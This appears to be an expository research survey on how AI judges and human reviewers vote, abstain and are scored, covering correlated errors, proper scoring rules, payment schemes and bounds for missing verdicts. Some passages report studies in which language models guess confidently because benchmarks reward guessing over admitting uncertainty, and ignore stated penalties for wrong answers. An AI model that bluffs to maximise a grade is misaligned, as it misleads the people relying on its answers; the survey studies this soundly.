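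In practice, judges' errors can be very highly correlated. Yang and colleagues repeatedly sampled the same judge on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. One small Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. On this set, predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, and predictions from the beta-binomial model by 0.8. Panels that mixed models also did worse than independent judges would have. None of these judges could abstain, but a vote-margin rule would not filter out the errors they shared.

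### A panel that predicts web-page tests

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested a vote-margin rule against real-world outcomes. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to different groups of visitors and compares, for example, how many buy something. Squoosh showed screenshots of both versions to an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and collected 16 to 20 votes per test on which version had won. The judge had to pick a winner in every vote, and only the panel as a whole could abstain.

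Accuracy is misleading here because the new version, B, had won about three-quarters of the tests in the company's data. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between verdicts and outcomes, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The chance figure comes from how often the judge picks each version and how often each version wins. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse.

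On 330 tests, the ungated panel had a kappa of 0.14. Many of the recorded winners were unreliable, however, because 44% came from tests with no statistically significant difference between the versions. The table shows kappa for the tests with a significant result.

| Margin required | Share of all tests answered | Kappa on reliable results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
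| 0.6 | 49% | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.56 |
| 1 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.17 | −0.15 to 0.49 |

Requiring a margin of 0.6 nearly tripled kappa, but the intervals are wide and overlap. Dooskin chose the 0.6 margin after comparing four options, which favours an option that did well by chance. Stricter margins gave lower estimates of kappa, although the decline could also be due to chance because there were so few tests.

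Squoosh then tried the unanimity rule on 109 tests that it had set aside, and the panel was unanimous on 33 of them. B had won 31 of the 33. The panel picked A six times, wrongly each time, and missed both of A's real wins. It was therefore right on 25 of 33, or 75.8%, while always answering B would have been right on 93.9%. By chance, a judge that picks A this often would be right 78.0% of the time, so kappa is

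$$\frac{0.758 - 0.780}{1 - 0.780} = -0.10.$$

Dooskin had calculated in advance that about 140 unanimous answers would be needed to confirm the effect, so 33 were far too few. The follow-up also tested unanimity rather than the more promising 0.6 margin. It did show that the panel's answers were repeatable, since an earlier run had also been unanimous on 31 of the 33 tests and gave the same answer on all 31.

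The judges gave repeatable answers about web design, but their answers matched each other much more closely than they matched the outcomes. Gemini 3 Flash and a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with a kappa of 0.74, and two versions of the prompt for Flash agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Each of these judges agreed with the outcomes with a kappa of only about 0.2. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from one judge carried as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. This estimate reflects how similar the votes were, whether right or wrong, so a low number would not be a problem if most of the votes were right.

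Mixing models didn't help much. A panel with eight votes from each of the two models had a kappa of 0.34 when unanimous, compared with 0.31 for a Flash-only panel. The highest kappa, 0.39, came from answering only when both models' full panels were unanimous, which reduced coverage to 21%.

Fifteen human specialists with at least two years' experience of A/B testing judged 50 of the tests and did no better. They agreed with one another at 0.53, so their 15 votes carried about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. They agreed with the outcomes at −0.03, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Their most confident answers had a kappa of −0.01, so letting the unsure specialists abstain would probably not have helped.

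### Wrong answers that pass a strict vote

Voting rules work well for some kinds of error. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish questions that bewilder a model from questions that deceive it. When a question is bewildering, the votes scatter over many wrong answers, so none reaches a strict threshold. A deceptive question draws the votes to the same wrong answer, which can then reach the threshold.

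They tested this on arithmetic with 50 copies of an older model, Llama 3 70B. Each copy answered, and the program abstained if too few agreed. As the agreement threshold rose, the share of the program's answers that were correct increased from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on expressions with several operations. A stricter threshold can never increase the number of problems answered correctly, because it only removes answers.

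On deceptive questions, a stricter agreement rule does harm, as it did in Koriat's model of human confidence. Suppose nine independent copies each have a 60% chance of choosing the same wrong answer and a 40% chance of being right. A simple majority is right 27% of the time, but when the panel is unanimous, it is right only 2.5% of the time. Safety reviews usually have only two possible verdicts, so wrong votes can't split among several answers. A margin rule can still catch pure guessing, which tends to produce a close vote, but a shared mistake doesn't tend to produce one.

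How often a unanimous panel is wrong depends on the questions. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, to each question in a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set written for experts, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The vote alone cannot distinguish these wrong answers from the unanimous answers that were right.

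Wang, Wang and Yang therefore tested whether the model would keep its unanimous answers when challenged. The model writes search queries meant to find evidence against the unanimous answer, and a program retrieves matching medical texts. Given those texts, the model then answers the question eight more times. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. The relevant texts seem to have caused these changes. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without any texts changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in the first set, and irrelevant texts changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

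A changed answer is only modest evidence of an error, though, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. In one version of the test on the first set, the texts came with a neutral instruction, and the majority changed for 12.0% of the 100 wrong answers and 3.6% of the 646 right ones (about 23). Most of the answers that changed had therefore been right, and 88 wrong answers did not change.

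The full system also checks whether the eight explanations support one another, then combines the two signals and sets a threshold for abstaining. With a 15% error target, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The error rate across all the unanimous answers was 13.4%. The system abstained on many of them partly because it had too little calibration data to establish that their error rate was within the target. With more data, it could answer 89%.

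The calibration data also had to match the questions. When one threshold was used for all questions, whether or not the first vote was unanimous, one method had a 15.7% error rate, above the 10% target, and another certified no answers. Pooling two sets of medical questions also resulted in no certified answers. In all these tests, each of the eight samples had to answer, and only the system as a whole could abstain.

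### Judges that can decline for themselves

Two studies let the judges themselves abstain. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges that use a 1-to-10 scale to score answers to questions about images. The researchers removed the image, the question or both, and checked whether the score dropped, as it should when the judge can no longer tell whether the answer is right. They measured the drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so going from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. They then repeated the test with an "N/A" option for cases with too little evidence.

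| Judge | Share of all test cases marked N/A | Average fall without N/A option | Average fall in remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17.2% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.1% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 6.5% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

For all three judges, the remaining scores were less sensitive to missing evidence than the full set had been. This is probably because the judges used N/A when they noticed that evidence was missing, so the remaining scores came mainly from cases where they hadn't noticed. Marking the noticed cases N/A was correct, and the judges may have handled more cases properly overall. But a developer who looked only at the numerical scores would see a less reliable set than before. Each judge worked alone, so no other reviewer could make up for the abstentions.

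The panel in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to one whose members can each abstain. Three AI judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) checked claims against written evidence. Each could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient, and the majority decided. "Conflicting" is a verdict about the evidence, but a judge who gives it, like one who abstains, doesn't say whether the claim is true.

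The dataset labels 150 claims "conflicting". The panel chose "supports" or "refutes" on 28 of them, even though the prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. One of the 28 was the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but described a possible risk for people with lung disease who wear certain masks for a long time. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the panel's 28 answers may be defensible.

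Four newer judges, tested individually, made the same kind of error on 21% to 48% of these claims. When Xu separately asked two of them whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 said yes for 28 of 45. Allowing judges to abstain therefore isn't enough to make them do so when the evidence conflicts, and Pan and colleagues found the same with rubrics that didn't determine a winner.

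Xu could examine all three votes for 27 of the panel's 28 errors on conflicting claims. In 14, all the judges had chosen the same side. In the other 13, one judge had voted "conflicting" instead of taking a side, and the other two had outvoted it. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict would have cut these errors from 28 to 15. It would also have lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%, because judges sometimes voted "conflicting" where the dataset had no conflict.

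On the conflicting claims, dropping the votes of judges who decline would have been worse than the majority rule. The 13 split decisions would still have been wrong, but would have looked unanimous, at two votes to none. Whenever two judges declined and one took a side, the majority rule would correctly withhold a direction, but dropping the two votes would let the third judge decide alone.

None of these experiments measures how a mixed panel's results change when the unsure judges drop out instead of voting. Wang, Xie and colleagues came near to this by giving more weight to the more confident models in each debate. On average, this changed the share of lists containing the right answer by only 0.6 percentage points. But the program recalibrated the cutoff, which keeps that share near its target whatever the weights, so the result is only weak evidence of whether the confident models were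 more often right.

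## Scoring rules and payments that decide who answers

A developer can also influence who abstains by deciding what a wrong verdict costs. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for a right verdict, loses $c$ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. A reviewer who thinks a verdict has probability $p$ of being right expects to score

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

by giving it. This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when

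$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

To get the highest expected score, a reviewer should answer when more than 50% sure if the penalty $c$ is 1, 75% sure if it is 3, and 90% sure if it is 9. This is equivalent to Chow's rule, with a penalty of 3 corresponding to a cost of 0.25 for an abstention.

### Who leaves as the penalty rises

The $p$ in this formula is the reviewer's belief, which may be wrong. For example, a panel might have six careful reviewers, who are right 70% of the time and know it, and three overconfident ones, who are right 55% of the time but think they are right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 3, a careful reviewer expects to lose 0.20 points per case by answering, and so abstains. An overconfident reviewer expects to gain 0.60 points per case and answers, but their actual expected score is $0.55 - 3 \times 0.45 = -0.80$ points per case.

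| Penalty | Threshold | Careful reviewers | Overconfident reviewers | Their true expected score | Share of votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Answer | Answer | +0.10 | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | Answer | Answer | −0.35 | 65% |
| 3 | 75% | Abstain | Answer | −0.80 | 55% |
| 6 | 86% | Abstain | Answer | −2.15 | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | Abstain | Abstain | 0 | No votes |

Any penalty between about 2.3 and 9 leaves only the overconfident reviewers. No penalty removes them and keeps the careful ones.

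Scores eventually show which reviewers are overconfident, if someone checks the verdicts. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, an overconfident reviewer expects to be 6 points up after ten checked answers but is on average 8 points down. About one such reviewer in ten will still break even or better by luck. After 40 checked answers, fewer than one in a hundred will. But if the developer checks one verdict in twenty, 40 checks take 800 verdicts, and all of those votes count in the meantime. When a panel makes a single important decision, the penalty comes too late to affect it.

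### Double or nothing

Crowdsourcing platforms let developers pay workers but not fine them, so penalties are hard to impose. Platforms usually pay per completed task, which encourages workers to answer everything. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents a payment rule that sets a confidence threshold for answering without the payment ever falling below zero.

The developer hides a few test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and lets workers skip any question. Each worker's pay starts at a small amount. A right answer to a test question multiplies it by $1/T$, where $T$ is the threshold. A skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

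In Shah and Zhou's example, the threshold is 50% and there are three test questions. Pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. A worker who gets all three right earns the maximum of 80 cents, one who gets two right and skips the third earns 40, and one who skips all three earns 10. A single wrong answer reduces the pay to zero.

To see why this sets the threshold at $T$, suppose a worker's other answers have brought the pay to $m$. Skipping the next test question keeps the pay at $m$. Answering it raises the pay to $m/T$ with probability $p$ and reduces it to zero otherwise. The expected pay from answering is therefore $pm/T$, which exceeds $m$ exactly when $p$ exceeds $T$. Because $m$ cancels out, the decision doesn't depend on the worker's other answers. Workers don't know which questions are tests, so they should treat every question this way.

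Taking everything for one mistake looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no milder payment will do if the developer adds one modest requirement, which they call "no free lunch". If every test answer a worker attempted is wrong, the worker must get the minimum pay, here zero. The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly $T$, who must be indifferent between answering and skipping. With the other answers held fixed, the payments $f$ must therefore satisfy

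$$T\,f(\text{right}) + (1-T)\,f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip}).$$

Under the requirement, someone who gets the first test question wrong and skips the rest is paid zero. If this person had answered the second question instead, the left side of the equation would be a weighted average of the pay for a right answer and the pay for a wrong one, and it must equal zero. Since pay can't be negative, both amounts are zero. Repeating the argument for the remaining questions shows that one wrong answer always reduces the pay to zero. The equation then reduces to $f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})/T$, which is the multiplication rule.

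A scheme that adds up rewards can set the same threshold, but it pays more to people who contribute nothing. In the 80-cent example, it would pay about 27 cents for each right answer, 13 for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. A worker who skips everything would earn 40 cents, compared with 10 under double or nothing, and a worker who guesses at random between two options would earn the same amounts on average. Shah and Zhou show that the 10 cents for skipping everything can't fall to zero, because a worker who was unsure of every question would then have no reason to skip them all.

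An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, tested the scheme on nine tasks, from labelling images to recognising speech. In each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions and received the double-or-nothing payment, and 35 could also state how sure they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, for about the same total cost. On the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes of 3 to 11 of these workers were also more accurate in most cases, often with half the errors or fewer.

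The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the skip button, because the comparison group had neither. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the payment in so short a time. Their simulations don't test overconfidence, because the simulated workers' beliefs were either exactly right or scattered evenly around the truth.

With a 75% threshold and the same three tests, pay would start at about 34 cents. The careful reviewers from the earlier panel would skip everything and keep the 34 cents. The overconfident ones would expect to average 58 cents but would actually average 13. The careful reviewers would earn more, but all the votes would still come from the overconfident ones.

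### Reviewers who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that reviewers care only about their average pay. Most people also dislike uncertain pay, and skipping is the safe choice. Suppose a reviewer values money in proportion to its square root, so that four times the pay feels only twice as good. Under double or nothing, this reviewer should answer only when $p$ exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. If the developer designed the payment for a 75% threshold, the actual threshold is about 87%.

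If two reviewers both know they are right 80% of the time, the one who minds risk less may therefore cast all the votes while the other abstains. If attitudes to risk are unrelated to accuracy, the developer gets fewer votes, but they are just as accurate. But the payment will make the panel more lenient if people who are cautious about money also tend to be stricter about harm.

Shah and Zhou extend their theory to risk-averse workers but doubt that risk aversion matters much in practice. Each task pays a few tens of cents, and workers do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. This argument is reasonable for routine labelling but less so for an expert reviewer with a large bonus at stake. In theory, the developer can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets for one fixed prize. Doubling the tickets doubles the chance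 of winning, so a reviewer who maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer a safe number of tickets to a risky one with the same average.

Contests in which only the top scorer wins a prize encourage uncertain reviewers to answer. A safe, average score wins nothing, so answering can be the better choice even when its expected score is negative.

### Asking for a probability

Instead of offering a skip, a developer can ask every reviewer for a probability and score it. The Brier score, one of the oldest methods, takes the squared difference between the reported probability $r$ that an output is unsafe and the truth, which is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Lower is better. If the reviewer really believes the probability is $p$, the expected score is

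$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The reviewer can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $r$ equals $p$, so the best report is an honest one. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper."

Asking reviewers for a probability and grading it with the Brier score, where lower is better, keeps careful reviewers in the count. A reviewer who is 70% sure, and is right 70% of the time, reports 0.7 and averages 0.21. Overconfident reviewers who report 0.9 but are right 55% of the time average 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always reporting 0.5.

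Until someone checks their answers, though, the overconfident reviewers may have even more influence than under majority voting. A standard way to combine independent probabilities is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A report of 0.9 then has 2.6 times the weight of a report of 0.7. If the developer learns from past cases that the overconfident reviewers' reports of 0.9 are correct only 55% of the time, a careful reviewer's 0.7 gets about four times the weight of an overconfident reviewer's 0.9. No later correction could recover the careful reviewers' information if they had used a skip button instead.

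Developers can train AI models in the same way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model gives an answer and the probability that it is right. Its training reward is a point for a right answer minus a Brier score. If the two parts have equal weight, a model that is right with probability $p$ and reports $p$ honestly earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

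### Averages over answered cases

These incentives fail if the developer averages a reviewer's scores over only the cases they answered. Another answer then raises the average only if its expected score is above the current average. Skipping a hard case keeps the average higher, which gives the reviewer more reason to skip the next-hardest one.

Suppose a reviewer has four cases, with confidence of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. The expected scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The reviewer maximises the expected total by answering the first two, and answering the third makes no difference to it. If the score is averaged per answer, the reviewer does best by answering only the first. Averaged Brier scores, where lower is better, have the same flaw. The reviewer would average about 0.15 by reporting honestly on all four cases and 0.05 by reporting only on the first.

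The remedy is to give every skipped case a fixed score and include it in the average. With the Brier score, if a skip scores 0.19, reviewers should expect to do better by answering whenever they are at least 75% sure. A score of 0.25 never makes skipping worthwhile, because a reviewer can always expect to do at least as well by reporting an honest probability.

### Betting on a verdict

Reviewers can also bet on their verdicts. In a simple version, each reviewer stakes some of their points on a verdict, and the panel weights each vote in proportion to its stake. Reviewers gain the amount they staked if the verdict is right and lose it if the verdict is wrong.

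Reviewers who cared only about expected winnings would stake everything whenever they were more than 50% sure, so stakes reveal how confident people are only because people are wary of losing. If reviewers value every doubling of their balance equally, the best stake is a fraction $2p-1$ of that balance, where $p$ is their probability of being right. Someone who is 70% sure would stake 40%, and someone who is 90% sure would stake 80%.

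If each of the nine reviewers from the earlier panel starts with 100 points, the six careful ones stake 240 points in total, and so do the three overconfident ones. The overconfident reviewers therefore get half the weight, although they are a third of the panel. This is still better than a penalty of 3, which would give them all the weight. An overconfident reviewer's balance also typically shrinks by a third with each settled bet, while a careful reviewer's grows by about 9%. At these rates, if nobody changes their beliefs, the overconfident reviewers' share of the stakes falls to about 28% after two settled cases and 8% after five.

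Betting, like penalties, works only if there is a right answer to judge reviewers against. With betting, a reviewer can also build up a large balance on ordinary outputs and then stake most of it on a misleading one, so a reviewer who has been accurate in the past can do more damage.

### Paying people for preferences

When annotators choose which of two chatbot answers they prefer, there may be no correct choice to check theirs against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pay them. In its model, an annotator compares some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Careful comparison takes effort, which the company can't observe directly. The company can only compare annotators' choices with an expert's, or check whether annotators agree with their own earlier choices.

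Comparing annotators with an expert works badly on close pairs. If 90% of people prefer A, two people who judge carefully agree 82% of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time. If 55% prefer A, careful people agree 50.5% of the time, so the check barely distinguishes careful annotators from guessers. Checking annotators against their own earlier answers can be more informative because it allows for honest differences in taste. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either.

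Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for reaching a set mark on such checks with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see the annotators' effort, but the loss shrinks faster under steadily rising pay as checks are added. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about a quarter under steadily rising pay and to a little under half under the bonus.

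The annotators in this model must always choose A or B. If a developer added a skip button and calculated the agreement rate only from answered pairs, annotators would gain by skipping close pairs, as they would with any average over answered cases. Paying for agreement also discourages dissent, because a reviewer who notices a danger that most experts miss can expect to earn more by voting "safe".

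### Grading that rewards guessing

AI models face similar incentives when developers grade and train them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent plausible answers partly because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets the penalty in the threshold formula to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

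The same would happen to AI judges if a developer counted every abstention as a mismatch and picked the judge that most often matched human labels.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Solving the threshold formula for the penalty gives this value. A model that knows the rule can guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do.

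*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how stating the scoring rule in the question changes which model a developer would choose. Four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This double-check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so ordinary grading would rate the models worse for using it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the double-check improved the score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, the models used it to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

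### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

In that experiment, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the double-check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. These negative scores mean that the models were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9.

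In other tests, penalties for wrong answers had almost no effect on how models responded. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At every penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is wrong on one question in ten has a net loss of about 9 points per question on average.

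Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same on very hard exam questions, even when they told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. When a program afterwards applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

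Instructions that spell out the procedure can work better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the prompt told models to rate their confidence silently, compare it with a threshold and then answer or abstain. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, but the results depended heavily on the wording. Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o erred in the other direction, abstaining on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

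Moon's own experiment separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. Twelve versions of small open models answered 500 factual questions with a stated threshold. One prompt gave only the scoring rule, and another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon also applied the threshold from outside, with a program that used the probability each model assigned to its answer being right, adjusted using questions with known answers. The table shows averages over the 12 models.

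| Threshold | Abstained, rule only | Abstained, with added line | Accuracy of answers, with added line | Abstained, outside threshold | Accuracy of answers, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% | 82% | 54% | 71% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% | 81% | 96% | 89% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, and changing the threshold had little effect. With the rule alone, models abstained slightly less at higher thresholds. An evaluator who saw only the 91% in the middle row might conclude that the models were following a strict rule, but they would have abstained just as often under a lenient one.

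Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that a particular answer was right and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate on its own answers by only 3.4 points.

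The outside threshold worked well partly because Moon adjusted it with questions from the same set used for testing. When Moon adjusted it on one trivia collection and tested it on another, the program answered too many questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them. All the tests used small models and short factual questions, so larger models or models acting as judges may behave differently.

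### Training with the penalty

Penalties have a much larger effect when they are part of training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model on mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. Accuracy on the answered problems rose from 88.6% to 95.8%. On logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every problem.

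They also combined the copies in a chain, in which the most cautious copy answers first and passes the problems it declines to the next. The chain got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. A majority vote over 16 attempts by the copy trained without a penalty got 91.1%.

Training one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states is harder than training a separate copy for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried it, abstention rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to a step in a common training method. The method samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward,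 and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The division removes the information about the penalty unless a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which is rare.

He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties didn't dominate training. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. At the 90% setting, accuracy was still about nine points below the target.

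Abstention learned in training can also fail when the threshold or prompt changes. Moon trained a model to abstain using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training examples, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. At 75%, it answered 1%, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%.

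## Estimating and limiting the effect of missing verdicts

Some reviewers will still abstain whatever the penalties and payments, so a developer has to judge the results from incomplete verdicts. Suppose a reviewer gives a verdict on 60 of 100 cases and gets 57 right, for a selective accuracy of 95%. If the reviewer had decided every case, the other 40 verdicts could have been anywhere from all wrong to all right, so accuracy on the full set would be between 57% and 97%.

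### Worst-case bounds

Economists call the ends of such a range worst-case bounds. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the principle that data alone never suffice, because every inference also needs assumptions about the population and the sampling. The bounds show how much one can conclude before making any assumption about the missing answers. With coverage $c$ and selective accuracy $A$,

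$$cA \;\le\; \text{accuracy on all cases} \;\le\; cA + (1-c).$$

The width of the range is $1-c$, the share of missing verdicts. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the same result for customer ratings and show that the observed answers alone can't support a narrower range. Collecting more cases doesn't narrow the range, which is still 40 percentage points wide with 100,000 cases and 60% coverage.

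If we assume only that the reviewer's forced answers to two-option questions would be right at least half the time, the range shrinks to 77–97%. But this assumption can fail, since most people do worse than chance on Koriat's misleading questions.

The same reasoning applies to a single panel decision. Suppose three of nine reviewers vote "safe", one votes "unsafe" and five abstain. "Safe" wins, but "unsafe" would have won if at least four of the five abstainers had voted for it. The chance of that is under 2% if each abstainer had a 25% chance of voting "unsafe", which matches the split among those who voted. It is 19% if each had a 50% chance, and 53% if each had a 70% chance. When the winner's lead is larger than the number of abstentions, the missing votes could not have changed the result.

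### What narrows the range

In a larger version of the example, the same reviewer sees 1,000 cases, gives verdicts on 600 and gets 570 of those right. The table shows what a developer might conclude with different kinds of extra information. The results are invented but consistent with one another, except for the weighted estimate, which is too high.

| Extra information | Estimated accuracy on all 1,000 cases |
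|---|---|
| None | 57% to 97% |
| The length of each case, used to weight the verdicts | 92% |
| A test in which random encouragement raises coverage to 80% | 71% to 91% |
| Forced verdicts on 100 of the 400 abstentions, drawn at random | 82% (95% interval 78% to 85%) |

Developers can weight verdicts using what they know about the skipped cases. Suppose half the cases are short conversations and half are long. The reviewer answers 90% of the short ones and gets 98% of those right, but answers only 30% of the long ones and gets 86% of those right. Long conversations therefore supply only a quarter of the verdicts. Weighting each verdict by 1 divided by the probability of answering gives verdicts on short conversations a weight of about 1.1 and verdicts on long ones about 3.3. Each group then makes up half the total weight, and estimated accuracy falls from 95% to 92%.

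Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It depends on a correct model of who responds, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) explains. A developer can instead predict the missing human ratings from an AI judge's ratings, or combine the two methods in a "doubly robust" estimate, which is valid if either model is correct. All three approaches assume what *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls selection on observables, which means that among cases that look alike in the records, whether the reviewer answered is unrelated to what the answer would have been. The assumption fails if the reviewer skips whichever long conversations are hardest to follow. The reviewer in the invented example does this, so the weighted estimate is ten points too high.

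Weighting also can't help with a type of case that nobody answers. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that annotators often concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs and leave weak or ambiguous ones unreviewed, so negative labels are systematically missing. Dividing cases into more detailed types leaves more types with too few labels. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) sorted simulated runs of AI agents into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the runs belonged to types with enough labels to estimate an AI judge's accuracy, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels. For runs without enough labels, they recommend reporting a range. In one example, the range for the success rate was 44.5% to 64.5%, which included the true rate of 52.5%, while extrapolating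 from short runs gave 43.1%.

An AI judge can help estimate the missing verdicts even when reviewers skip cases for reasons related to the answer. Suppose that of 100 outputs, reviewers call 20 unsafe and 40 safe, and skip 40. Depending on how they would have judged the skipped outputs, the unsafe share is between 20% and 60%. An AI judge flags 80% of the outputs that reviewers called unsafe, 10% of those they called safe, and 18 of the 40 they skipped. If those rates also hold for the skipped outputs, reviewers would have called 20 of the 40 unsafe, because $0.8 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 20 = 18$, which makes the overall unsafe share 40%.

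The judge's flags only need to be unrelated to skipping among cases where the reviewer would have given the same verdict, so the judge doesn't have to be accurate. With more possible answers, the result is usually a range. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, based on real customer-service conversations, AI readings narrowed that range by about 89%. The method could fail in safety review if a hidden danger causes reviewers to abstain and the AI judge to miss it.

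Selection models, which go back to the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s, use one equation to predict whether the reviewer answers and another to predict whether the answer is right. They allow the unexplained parts of these two outcomes to be correlated. To estimate that correlation convincingly, a developer needs a variable that affects whether the reviewer answers but not what the answer is.

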